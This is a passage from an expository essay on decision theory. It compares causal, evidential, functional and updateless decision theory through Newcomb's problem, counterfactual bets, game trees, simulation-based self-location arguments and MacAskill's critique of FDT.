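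After the coin has landed tails, paying costs her a dollar and refusing costs nothing, so a CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent also refuses. Her paying would be evidence that the predictor would have given her $2 on heads, but she knows that the coin did not land heads. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should take the best-paying act, so she should again refuse. Vaniver uses the bet to object to that principle, because the principle rules out "cooperating with yourself across empirical branches". Under FDT and UDT, she should pay.

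The predictor in this story made no mistake. The coin landed tails, as it does half the time. The bet therefore tests whether to stand by the best policy after bad luck, without also testing what to do when a reliable predictor fails. Vladimir Nesov published a puzzle of the same type, the counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, a few months before Dai's post.

### The policy as a strategy in a game

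Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, also replied to MacAskill. He used single-player extensive-form games, a standard object in game theory, to give "UDT gets the most utility" an exact meaning. He credits the idea to cousin_it's 2014 post, *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*.

An extensive-form game is a tree. Play begins at the root and ends at a leaf, and each leaf has a utility. At a *chance node*, fixed probabilities determine the next branch, and at a *decision node* the player chooses it. Decision nodes are grouped into *information sets*. The player knows which set she is in, but not which node. Her strategy assigns an act to each information set, so it is a policy. The solution of the game is the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree.

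Vaniver's bet, with a perfect predictor, can go on a tree like this:

1. The root is a chance node with two branches, heads and tails, each with probability 0.5.
2. After tails there is a decision node where the agent has lost. Paying leads to −$1 and refusing to $0.
3. After heads, the predictor works out what she would have done if she had lost. Another decision node represents this calculation. Paying leads to $2 and refusing to $0.
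4. Both decision nodes belong to the same information set, "I have lost", so her strategy must assign them the same act.

The best strategy for the whole tree is to pay, and it is worth $0.50. Now suppose she starts from the node after tails and looks only at the two leaves below it. Refusing is better there, by a dollar. According to Demski, CDT in effect requires *subgame-optimality*, which means that a strategy must also be best in each part of the game taken by itself, and UDT is what remains when this requirement goes. (By the textbook definition a subgame may not split an information set, so the term fits this tree only loosely.)

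In most single-player games, the best overall strategy also picks the best act at every point the player might reach. If she remembers everything and her acts affect only what comes after them, a strategy containing a bad act could be improved by changing that act. Choosing the best strategy and choosing the best act at each point give different answers in Vaniver's bet because the player's act after tails also determines what she collects after heads. Step 4 represents this by putting the two nodes in one information set, which amounts to assuming that she can't fool the predictor. If the nodes were in different sets, she could pay in the predictor's calculation and refuse in reality, and the bet would be worth a full dollar to her.

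In cousin_it's version, the agent may also randomize, with a separate coin toss each time she reaches an information set. This helps in the absent-minded driver problem, where a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. With the usual payoffs, he gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. A fixed rule gives him at most 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which has a maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. In the comments, Scott Garrabrant objected to assuming independent coin tosses, since an agent that is a deterministic program may have no access to them. cousin_it agreed that the model can do without randomness, which matters little outside the driver's problem.

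Demski thinks game trees also provide the formal test for whether a problem is "fair" that Yudkowsky and Soares lacked. A leaf's utility depends only on chance and on what the player does, so the tree cannot represent a predictor who rewards her for the theory she believes in. For any problem on such a tree, UDT by definition picks the strategy with the highest prior expected utility.

Some problems don't fit on a tree. cousin_it gives the example of a counterfactual mugging in which a mathematical fact, such as a digit of π, replaces the coin. An agent who calculated for long enough could find out the digit, and the tree does not show how she should take that into account. The model also doesn't cover games between players with different goals, but Dai's two copies want the same thing, so cousin_it can treat them as one player who moves twice.

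Demski also has to say where the prior comes from. His rule is that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. The construction of the transparent Newcomb problem includes the forecast and its 1 percent error rate, so the prior covers both full and empty boxes. If the problem consisted only of a million in one open box and a thousand in the other, UDT agents would take both, as CDT and EDT agents do. The rule works for problems in a philosophy paper, but an agent who finds herself in front of two boxes has to supply the construction herself, so it is partly up to her how much of what she knows belongs in the prior.

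### Do policies ignore evidence?

Demski had seen a draft of the critique and told MacAskill that FDT was meant to do well in expected utility as judged by the problem's prior. MacAskill remarked that the FDT paper never mentions this standard, and he argued that it is a bad one. Suppose he is choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He took FDT to recommend the avocado because it is the better choice by his prior, even though he should obviously have the hummus.

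Demski replied that the objection compares two sandwiches when it should compare policies. A policy can give one answer to the observation "I like hummus" and another to "I like avocado". Suppose the prior probability that he will find he likes avocado better is 0.7, and that his favourite is worth 10 to him and the other sandwich 6. Always choosing avocado then has a prior expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and always choosing hummus has a prior expected value of 7.2. Choosing whichever he turns out to like better has a prior expected value of 10. So the best policy by the prior tells him to eat the hummus if he finds he likes it better.

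Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT gives the same result. The agent sets her function's output for the observation "I like hummus", and that output controls what she eats only when she makes that observation. Hummus is better in those cases. MacAskill was right that the paper did not state the standard but wrong about which sandwich FDT recommends.

The sandwich case also shows when ranking policies by the prior amounts to ordinary updating. Write P(x) for the probability of making observation x. The value of a policy f is then

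EU(f) = Σ P(x) × E(u | x, f(x)),

provided that the payoff after each observation depends only on the act that f assigns to that observation. If P(x) does not depend on f either, the agent can maximize each term of the sum separately, and this means doing whatever is best by her posterior after each observation. Nobody forecasts what MacAskill will eat, so both conditions hold for the sandwiches.

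Predictors break one condition or the other. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the probability that the agent sees a full box is 0.99 if her policy is to take only that box when she sees it full, and 0.01 if her policy is to take both. In Vaniver's bet, the probability of tails stays at 0.5, but the agent's payoff after heads depends on what her policy has her do after tails. Demski's reply therefore refutes the objection that a policy must ignore evidence, but it leaves open why the agent should choose by her prior when choosing by her posterior would lead to a different act.

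One argument for using the prior is that an agent's preferences between policies can change with what she observes. After heads she prefers the policy of paying, which has just earned her $2, and after tails she prefers the policy of refusing. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld argues that she must therefore evaluate policies from before the observation if her preferences over them are to be consistent. But an agent who has seen tails may not care about ranking policies consistently and may only want to know whether to hand over the dollar. Whether a good policy makes each of its acts rational is a further question. Vaniver thinks she should pay, but grants that the case for counting everything her policy influences, instead of only the effects of her act, is not yet as compelling as it should be.

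## Could the agent be the simulation?

The case for taking both boxes assumes the agent knows that she is in front of the real boxes and that the predictor has already made its forecast. If the predictor has run a detailed and conscious simulation of her, as Neal supposes, she can't know this, because the simulation would have the same experience. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. CDT may then recommend taking one box on causal grounds, so she doesn't need to rank policies or reason about the output of her decision function.

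David Lewis came close to this idea in 1979. He called simulation the predictive process "par excellence" and imagined someone making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament and seeing whether it took the thousand. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed such replicas without asking how a person would know they were not the replica. Neal wrote a paper on the question in about 1986, but the journal *Mind* rejected it.

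The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had the idea independently and published it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. His chooser remembers a counsellor at summer camp who scolded him for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to know about the camp and everything else about him, since he could have used any other memory. Aaronson calls this prediction task "you-complete", after the NP-complete problems of computer science, where an efficient method for one problem would solve a whole class of them. He concludes that a reliable predictor must be running a copy of the chooser. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) he says that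 this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) makes the same argument but relies on functionalism about consciousness instead of Aaronson's definition of "you". It also answers Nozick's point about the onlooker who can see into the opaque box and would advise taking both. If the agent is the simulation, the onlooker may not be there. Neal thinks an onlooker who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box, presumably because he can't be sure he isn't simulated too.

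### Four possible states

Neal works through the argument with numbers in his August 2026 paper. The predictor measures the agent's brain and body in an examination room, then simulates her deliberation and her surroundings, since even a broken pencil lead might change her decision. The simulation finishes before the original reaches the boxes. Neal assumes that the agent wants the original to have the money, whether she is the original or the simulation. The table shows what the original receives in each of the four possible states.

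| State | Take one box | Take both boxes | Gain from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is the original, and the simulation took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| She is the original, and the simulation took both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| She is the simulation, and the original will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She is the simulation, and the original will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

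Taking both boxes is better in the first two states and taking one is better in the last two, so neither act dominates. In the terms of Lewis's formula for CDT, the agent now has to give some weight to a dependency hypothesis on which the contents of the box depend on her act. With equal credence in being the original and being the simulation, the causal gain from taking one box is

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

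R does not appear in this sum. The other instance's choice affects how much the original gets, but not the gain from taking one box.

For EDT, R is the probability that the other instance does the same as she does, whichever of the two she is. The values are

V(one box) = R × $1,000,000 + ½ × (1 − R) × $1,001,000

V(both) = ½ × (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

and the difference is $999,000 × R. At R = 0.99 that is $995,005 against $5,995, a gain of $989,010.

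When R is close to 1, EDT's figure is about twice CDT's, although both theories recommend the same act. Neal explains that two instances face this choice. If both take one box, each contributes $499,500, for a total of $999,000. CDT's figure includes only what this instance's choice causes. EDT's figure also includes the good news that the other instance has probably chosen the same way, which is worth less as R falls. At R = 0.5, this instance's choice is no evidence about the other's, so EDT's figure is $499,500, the same as CDT's.

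CDT's figure is independent of R only if errors occur because the simulation and the original choose differently. Neal also mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after an accurate simulation, so the simulation's choice no longer fully determines what goes into the box. If the assistant gets it wrong 30 percent of the time, taking one box raises the chance of the million by only 40 percentage points when the agent is the simulation. The advantage CDT calculates for taking one box then falls to $199,500, which is still large.

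### How likely is she to be the simulation?

According to FQXi's *Outside the Box*, an article from a research institute for foundational physics, the agent should always assume that she is the simulation. A much weaker assumption is enough for the argument. If c is her credence that she is the simulation, CDT favours one box when c × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × $1,000, or when c is above 1 in 1,001.

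Equal credence is the natural choice if the predictor always runs exactly one simulation. It is less clear what the agent should think if the predictor might not run one. In an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), a predictor with an accuracy of 0.75 tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it runs no simulation, and for its overall accuracy to be 0.75 it must fill the box half the time whatever the agent does. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails.

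This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they use a drug to make her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. Some say 1/2, because she knew she would wake up in any case and has learned nothing. Others say 1/3, and Neal defends that answer partly because it leads her to bet sensibly.

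An agent facing the coin-tossing predictor has a credence of 1/4 that she is the simulation on the first answer and 1/3 on the second. CDT then favors one box by $249,250 or about $332,667, so she takes one box either way. The two answers would lead to different choices if the prize were between $2,000 and $3,000. One-boxing is the better policy in advance if the prize is above $2,000. A CDT agent who accepts the second answer has the same cutoff, but one who accepts the first takes one box only if the prize is above $3,000. So whether CDT agrees with the best policy can depend on how the agent reasons about her own location.

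The argument also extends to cases where the agent can see the outcome. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post, notes that the argument may lead a CDT agent to pay in the counterfactual mugging. It also leads her to pay in Vaniver's bet. Suppose the predictor simulates her only if the coin lands heads, and the simulation believes it landed tails. An agent who sees tails is then as likely to be the simulation, after heads, as the original, after tails. Paying has an expected causal effect of ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, the same as the expected value of the policy of paying before the toss. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor has to find out what she would do if she saw a full box, so the simulation sees the million dollars before the predictor has decided whether to put it in the real box.

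In both cases, what she sees no longer proves what is really there. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs therefore doesn't apply, because it covers only agents who are certain of the state of the world. (In his case Bomb, it will matter whether the simulation sees a bomb.)

### Three simulations and a vote

If one simulation is not accurate enough, the predictor might run several and go by the majority. Neal takes the case of three simulations and lets the agent randomize. Each of the four instances, including the original, takes one box with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

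q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the original's expected payoff is

u = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

Setting the derivative of u to zero gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The solution that maximizes u is p ≈ 0.99983, where the original expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if every instance takes one box for certain. Each instance takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which gains the original nearly 17 cents on average in extra thousands. She loses only about 8 cents on average in missed millions, because the predictor leaves the box empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes.

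With one simulation, randomizing doesn't help. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will, Aaronson considers a chooser who takes one box with probability p and a predictor who fills the box with the same probability. The chooser's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, when the chooser always takes one box.

Neal uses the eight cents gained by randomizing to argue against the idea that the original and her simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. He suspects that some arguments for one-boxing rely on this idea. If it were true, any chance of taking both boxes would be a chance that all four instances did so and lost nearly a million. Randomizing helps only because one instance can take both boxes while the others take one.

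But the calculation doesn't show that the instances have different decision functions. All four use the same p, and Neal finds it by asking which shared p gives the best result. A UDT agent who could randomize would choose the same way. The absent-minded driver had to toss a fresh coin at each exit for the same reason.

Neal also checks that p would satisfy an agent in the middle of her deliberation. She has a 1/4 chance of being the original, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and then her choice matters only if the other two simulations are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her expected gain from taking one box is

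−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000,

which is zero at the same p. If she thinks of raising p slightly, taking both boxes looks better, and if she thinks of lowering it, taking one looks better, so she returns to where she was.

However, the same expression is also zero at p ≈ 0.00017 and negative for any p below that. A CDT agent who is nearly certain that all her other instances will take both boxes therefore has no causal reason to take only one, because her single vote would almost never change the majority. If every instance reasons this way, the original gets $1,000. A theory that compares whole policies would avoid this outcome. So the self-location argument allows a CDT agent to reach the best policy, but doesn't guarantee it when there are several simulations.

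### If the simulation has no experiences

The argument so far assumes the simulation is conscious. Neal allows that someone might think a detailed simulation would be a "zombie", a system that acts just like the agent but has no experiences. Anyone who thinks this knows she isn't a zombie and can infer she is the original. In Neal's view, she should then treat the forecast like one based on group statistics and take both boxes.

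The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog relies on this possibility in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Some of FDT's defenders had told him that the agent can't know whether she is the person or the algorithm inside the predictor. He replies that we can stipulate that the simulated algorithm is not conscious, in which case he knows he isn't the algorithm because he is conscious.

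A functionalist will reject this stipulation for a simulation as detailed as Neal's, because she thinks a system that does everything the agent's mind does must also have experiences. We can stipulate the payoffs in a thought experiment, but not which theory of consciousness is true. The argument can also affect an agent's choice without convincing her of functionalism. If she gives functionalism a 1 percent chance, her credence that she is the simulation should be between about 0.5 and 1 percent, depending on how she answers the Sleeping Beauty problem. This is at least five times the 1 in 1,001 that CDT needs.

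If the simulation is unconscious, the self-location reply fails, but FDT doesn't need it. An unconscious simulation of someone who reasons like Bentham's Bulldog would still reason "I am conscious, so I am the original" and take both boxes, and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. An FDT agent's graph has an arrow from her decision function to the forecast whether or not the simulation feels anything. Consciousness matters a great deal for CDT, however, because it is what makes a CDT agent unsure which instance she is.

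### Indexical selfishness

Bentham's Bulldog also objects that decision theory usually assumes agents are self-interested. If he were the simulation, he would care about what happened to the simulation, not about how much money the person outside received.

*Indexical selfishness* means caring about what happens to oneself in particular, and not about an exact copy or simulation of oneself. Neal accepts that an agent with this attitude should decide as if she were the original, because if she is the simulation, the predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she chooses, and nothing in the boxes can benefit her. EDT then recommends one box and CDT recommends both, for the usual reasons. Her selfishness has to be nearly complete to change CDT's answer. With equal credence in being either instance, CDT still favours one box if the simulation values a dollar for the original more than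 a thousandth as much as the original does.

When a reader of his blog asked about the simulated chooser, Aaronson answered that her goal is "by assumption" to maximize what the real chooser earns. Bentham's Bulldog denies that assumption. Neal offered a better answer in 2006 by supposing that the agent had always meant to give the money to a worthy charity. The simulation and the original then want the charity to get the million for the same reasons, and neither has to care about the other.

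Neal now argues that it would be bizarre for a simulated agent who wants the money for herself to be indifferent to the original, since their thoughts are nearly identical and she is never sure that she isn't the original. He also doubts that this indifference is coherent, because it would require concern for "me" apart from any concern for people who resemble me. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so I would then have no reason to care about my future self either. Since every decision is about the future, egoism would undermine itself.

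An egoist can reasonably answer that she cares about her future self because that person will grow out of her present self, with her memories and plans. The original doesn't grow out of the simulation. They share a past up to the scan and then separate, and one of them ends. Neal's argument works against an egoist who cares only about the present moment, but not against one who cares about whoever continues her own life. Most people would probably feel some sympathy for somebody so like themselves, and a thousandth part is not much to ask, but rationality doesn't require that sympathy.

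Wei Dai has pointed out that UDT can't express this kind of selfishness. A UDT agent assigns utility to whole histories of the world, but an indexically selfish agent needs to assign it to *centred* histories, which also specify who in the history is "me". In one history, the simulation takes one box, the predictor ends the simulation, and the original leaves with a million. The selfish agent values this history at a million if she is the original and at nothing if she is the simulation, but UDT allows it only one value.

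An agent who follows UDT doesn't have to value all copies equally. She could count only the money that goes to the flesh-and-blood person, for instance. But her weights must stay fixed even when she discovers which copy she is. Dai regards this as a real limitation of UDT for humans, who plausibly do have indexical values, and as less of a problem for an AI, which he sees no reason to design with such values.

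A selfish agent would often want to bind herself in advance. Suppose she is equally likely to be either instance, the simulation is perfect, and she can commit both instances to the same act before choosing. Committing them to one box is worth ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000 to her, while committing them to both boxes is worth ½ × $1,000 = $500, so she would commit them to one box. Some have argued that her selfishness merely reflects a failure to make a useful commitment. Dai replies that she may not have made any commitment. In that case, he doesn't know how to show that she is irrational, given what she cares about now, unless indexical values are themselves mistaken in some way.

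### Does accuracy require simulation?

Neal's entire calculation also depends on the predictor having run a simulation. He assumes the agent either knows this or infers it from the predictor's record. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* likewise relies on the claim that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator.

Aaronson agreed with a student that limited data would probably predict people very well most of the time. He had once written a simple program that guessed whether a person would next type "f" or "d". It was right about 70 percent of the time, because people alternate too often, and Aaronson couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked. It did no better than chance against one student. The program is clearly not a copy of the person typing, but 70 percent is far above the 50.05 percent at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing in the ordinary problem.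 The self-location argument therefore can't support one-boxing in every case where EDT recommends it.

The inference from accuracy to simulation is more plausible when the accuracy is nearly perfect. Neal thinks such accuracy requires simulation because a predictor who is right 9,999 times in 10,000 must also succeed with people whose choice depends on whether some old memory happens to surface. In 2006 he put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to take the problem seriously without simulation or backward causation, asking for at least a hint of how else the predictor could do it.

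In the comments on Aaronson's post, a reader named Wolfgang suggested that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a chooser knew and accepted it. The predictor would expect such people to take one box, so they would do better by taking both. But the predictor would be wrong about anyone who did this, so it could rely on the check and stay nearly perfect only if few people did. Whether an agent can infer that the predictor has simulated her thus depends on whose choices make up its record. Simulation is a good explanation if the record includes many people who tried to outguess the predictor, or who chose by counting letters in the names of summer camps, but a questionnaire might have been enough if the record consists of people who had settled views on the problem.

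Neal himself doubts whether anyone could simulate a human being well enough. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown physical state without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation is impossible. An imperfect one might be good enough if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain. Neal thinks that it is probably possible in principle to create a conscious being quite similar to the agent, but that for some people this being would often choose differently from the original.

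If the rules of Newcomb's problem require the agent to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, Neal would say that no Newcomb problem with very high accuracy is possible. Either way, he denies that the appeal of one-boxing at an accuracy near 1 is evidence for EDT, because CDT also recommends one-boxing in the only such cases he thinks conceivable. This defence of CDT depends on the claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation.

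For an artificial intelligence running on a digital computer, the technical obstacles disappear. Neal observes that a predictor could copy the agent's state exactly, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and obtain a perfect forecast. But he doubts that the right choice for such an agent must be the same as for a human. We may first have to decide whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or one, and he finds neither answer comfortable. If they produce two, a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also produce two. If they produce one, a barely visible difference in the colours of the two environments might be enough to make them two.

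In Newcomb's problem, though, whether the two runs are one being or two affects the size of the gain from taking one box more than it affects which choice is better. If they are one being, her choice determines what both runs do, and taking one box gains the original $999,000. If they are two beings, each gains the original an expected $499,500 by taking one box, which gives her a reason to do so if she cares what the original receives.

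## When does a prediction depend on the agent's decision procedure?

FDT's advice depends on whether the predictor simulates the agent, goes by her earlier choices or goes by what people like her usually do.

A single sum shows where the theories differ. Each has the agent suppose that she takes one box, then suppose that she takes both, and work out how probable the million is on each supposition. Write D for the first probability minus the second. Taking one box is then better than taking both by

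D × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

so she should take one box if D is above 0.001. Under CDT, D is zero, because her act has no effect on the box. Under EDT, D is 2R − 1, which is 0.98 at an accuracy of 0.99. Under FDT, D is the amount by which the probability would change if F, the output of her decision function, were different.

### From simulation to group statistics

If the predictor runs an exact simulation, its forecast is F's output, so D is 1 and an FDT agent gains $999,000 by taking one box.

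Now suppose that the predictor uses an approximate model, which reproduces her reasoning 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses at random. If F returns "one box", the million is there with probability 0.9, and if F returns "both", with probability 0.1. The difference, D, is 0.8, so she gains $799,000 on average by taking one box. This calculation assumes we know how often the model's forecast would have changed along with F.

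Past behaviour is harder to place. If the predictor has watched her choose between the same boxes before, those choices were also outputs of her decision function, provided she still reasons as she did then. An FDT agent would draw an arrow from F to the earlier choices, and another from them to the forecast. If the predictor knows only that she pays her bills late, there may be no arrow to draw. (Strictly, F is her function's output for the beliefs she has now, and these have changed since the earlier choices. FDT has no rule for how much that matters.)

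A predictor that uses group statistics may know only which group the agent belongs to. Her choice and those of others in the group may share causes, but the predictor has not computed or represented her decision function. D is then normally zero, and FDT recommends taking both boxes.

### The nationality predictor

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the motivation for FDT. A predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, and most ways of achieving that don't involve running the agent's algorithm. In one of his examples, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor asks only whether the agent is Scottish or English. In another, the predictor paints the transparent box green because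 it knows that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind.

Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this and take both boxes in such cases. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

Demski's answer is clearly right if the agent knows the predictor's method. A Scot who knows that it predicts by nationality can infer before choosing that the million is probably there, and her choice gives her no further evidence. She is in the same position as the philosophy student on Neal's game show, except that her news is good. EDT therefore also recommends taking both boxes, as it does with the green box if she has noticed how much she wants it. All three theories agree here, so the cases don't count against FDT in particular.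 If every Scot reasoned this way, the predictor's statistics would soon be out of date, but that gives no individual Scot a reason to leave the thousand.

MacAskill's objection is stronger when the agent doesn't know which group the predictor has put her in. Her choice is then still evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking one box while FDT recommends taking both.

### A predictor that someone could build

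Neal describes a predictor of this kind that sorts people into categories and needs only today's technology. The categories can depend on attributes such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether someone has taken a philosophy course. In one of his examples, 80 percent of the population belongs to a category in which 5 percent of people take one box, and the other 20 percent belongs to a category in which 55 percent do.

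If the predictor forecasts whatever most people in a category do, it correctly predicts about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, it can fill the box for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9 percent of the first. It then correctly predicts about 77 percent of each group, which is easily accurate enough for EDT to favour taking one box.

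The predictor needs data on how people choose when they believe its forecasts are accurate, but at first the forecasts aren't accurate. Neal's solution is to lie to the first participants about R, then try other values until the claimed accuracy is one the predictor can achieve. Two psychologists, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, told a similar lie in an experiment they published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program with a good record had forecast their choices from their answers to earlier questions, and 65 percent of them took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Neal thinks this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using data from the same 40 people.

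Participants also must not know both their own category and how often the predictor fills the box for that category. An agent may well not know her category if it depends on something like brain volume or a gene variant, which would make this a genuine Newcomb problem.

The average winnings in the two-category example help to show why Neal still recommends taking both boxes:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
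|---|---|---|
| First category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall because 73 percent of them belong to the second category, compared with about 11 percent of two-boxers. Within each category, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. The agent doesn't know which category she is in, but her choice can't change it.

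To reach readers who still favour one box, Neal offers an even simpler case, the *impersonal Newcomb problem*. The predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. If most people in the population would take one box, it puts the million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. The agent knows only that the proportion of one-boxers, q, is either R or 1 − R. If she gives each possibility a prior of 0.5 and regards herself as typical, then by Bayes' rule

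P(q = R | she takes one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

At R = 0.8, EDT values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000, so it recommends one box. But either everybody gets the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Defenders of one-boxing can therefore no longer argue that one-boxers end up richer.

Neal connects these cases to a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, not how much they want to smoke. The agent has no urge that would reveal whether she has the lesion, so the tickle defense doesn't apply and EDT tells her to refrain. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He also imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion, reading and much else. The agent can't tell which of these differences connect her choice with the forecast. If she knew the full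 causal story, whatever it was, taking both boxes would clearly be better, so he concludes that she should take both even though she doesn't know it.

A defender of EDT can reject that last step. John Pollock made a similar argument about a predictor that reads a gene. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that an agent who learns which gene she has faces a new problem, because her choice is no longer evidence about the box. Assuming that this change makes no difference would beg the question against EDT. But FDT's defenders can't use Ahmed's reply against Neal, since they already agree that one should smoke when the lesion doesn't depend on F.

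An FDT agent has to consider whose choices the predictor sampled. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people sampled in the impersonal problem reason exactly as she does. Of the other 70, 30 take one box and 40 take both. If F returns "one box", 60 of the 100 take one box and everybody gets the million. If it returns "both", only 30 take one box and nobody gets the million. D is 1, so FDT recommends one box. If instead only 5 people share her reasoning, and 40 of the other 95 take one box while 55 take both, most of the sample takes both boxes whatever F returns, so FDT recommends both. Even a forecast from group statistics can therefore depend on her decision function, and to know whether it does, she needs to know who counts as reasoning the way she does.

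### A sudden switch along a gradual series

MacAskill also objects that FDT treats predictions very differently from statistical regularities, though there is no sharp line between them. He starts with a physical condition S, similar to the lesion, which inclines people to take one box and also causes the million to be there. FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then adds another agent, who looks at S and puts the million in the box if S will make the chooser take one box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's adherents will now recommend taking one box, because someone is making a prediction. But it seems arbitrary that the other agent's involvement should matter so much, especially since she might barely understand what she is doing. In a second series of cases, S gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice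 from two boxes to one.

An FDT agent should take both boxes throughout the first series, because someone who reads S off a scan has represented S and not the chooser's decision function. The second series is more troublesome because it ends with something that models the chooser's reasoning.

A defender of FDT can reply that any rule for maximizing expected utility switches abruptly somewhere. EDT switches from two boxes to one as R passes 0.5005, and nobody thinks this refutes it. But the two acts have the same value at that accuracy, so it hardly matters which one the agent chooses near it. Suppose instead that accuracy stays at 0.99 throughout MacAskill's series, and that a forecast either depends on F or doesn't. Under FDT, D then jumps from 0 to 0.98, and the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000. By contrast, D stays at 0 under CDT and at 0.98 under EDT.

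So the reply succeeds only if dependence comes in degrees, which it plausibly does. A device halfway along the series might model how the agent weighs money but not how she responds to arguments. Its forecast would follow F in some cases and S in others. If the proportion of cases in which it follows F rises gradually, so does D, and the advice switches when D reaches 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. FDT still has no way to calculate D between the two ends of the series.

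Bentham's Bulldog raises the more basic objection that FDT's advice can differ between two methods of prediction even if both are perfectly correlated with the agent's choice. This should trouble defenders of EDT more than defenders of CDT, who already think the right choice can depend on what explains a correlation.

### Two calculators

Suppose a foreign calculator works just like a familiar one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the familiar one doesn't. MacAskill asks whether the two run the same algorithm. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the algorithms differ. If it means "positive" there, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. If so, whether the predictor ran the agent's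 algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret its outputs, and so does FDT's advice.

For choosing between boxes, though, we don't need to settle what the sign means. Anyone who sees −7336 on the foreign display can work out that the familiar one shows 7336. Pragmatic FDT, a variant that an academic decision theorist proposed in July 2026, relies on this point. Two functions f and g match if there is a relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

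g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹.

If we translate an input of g into an input of f, apply f, and translate the output back, we get g's output. Mathematicians call such functions isomorphic. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs. In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs determine the relabelling, since the output that leads the predictor to fill the box corresponds to "one box".

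MacAskill foresaw a problem with answers of this kind. If we can choose any relabelling, many physical processes run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm, and then supposing a different output for F would mean supposing a different economy. Under pragmatic FDT, a match counts only if the agent can understand it and benefit from acting on it, and nobody has proposed such a match with the economy. This seems a good answer, because a match like the one between the calculators lets us enter a new sum on one and predict what the other will show. Someone could pair past states of the economy with past outputs of F only after seeing both, and the pairing would not help predict the next pair.

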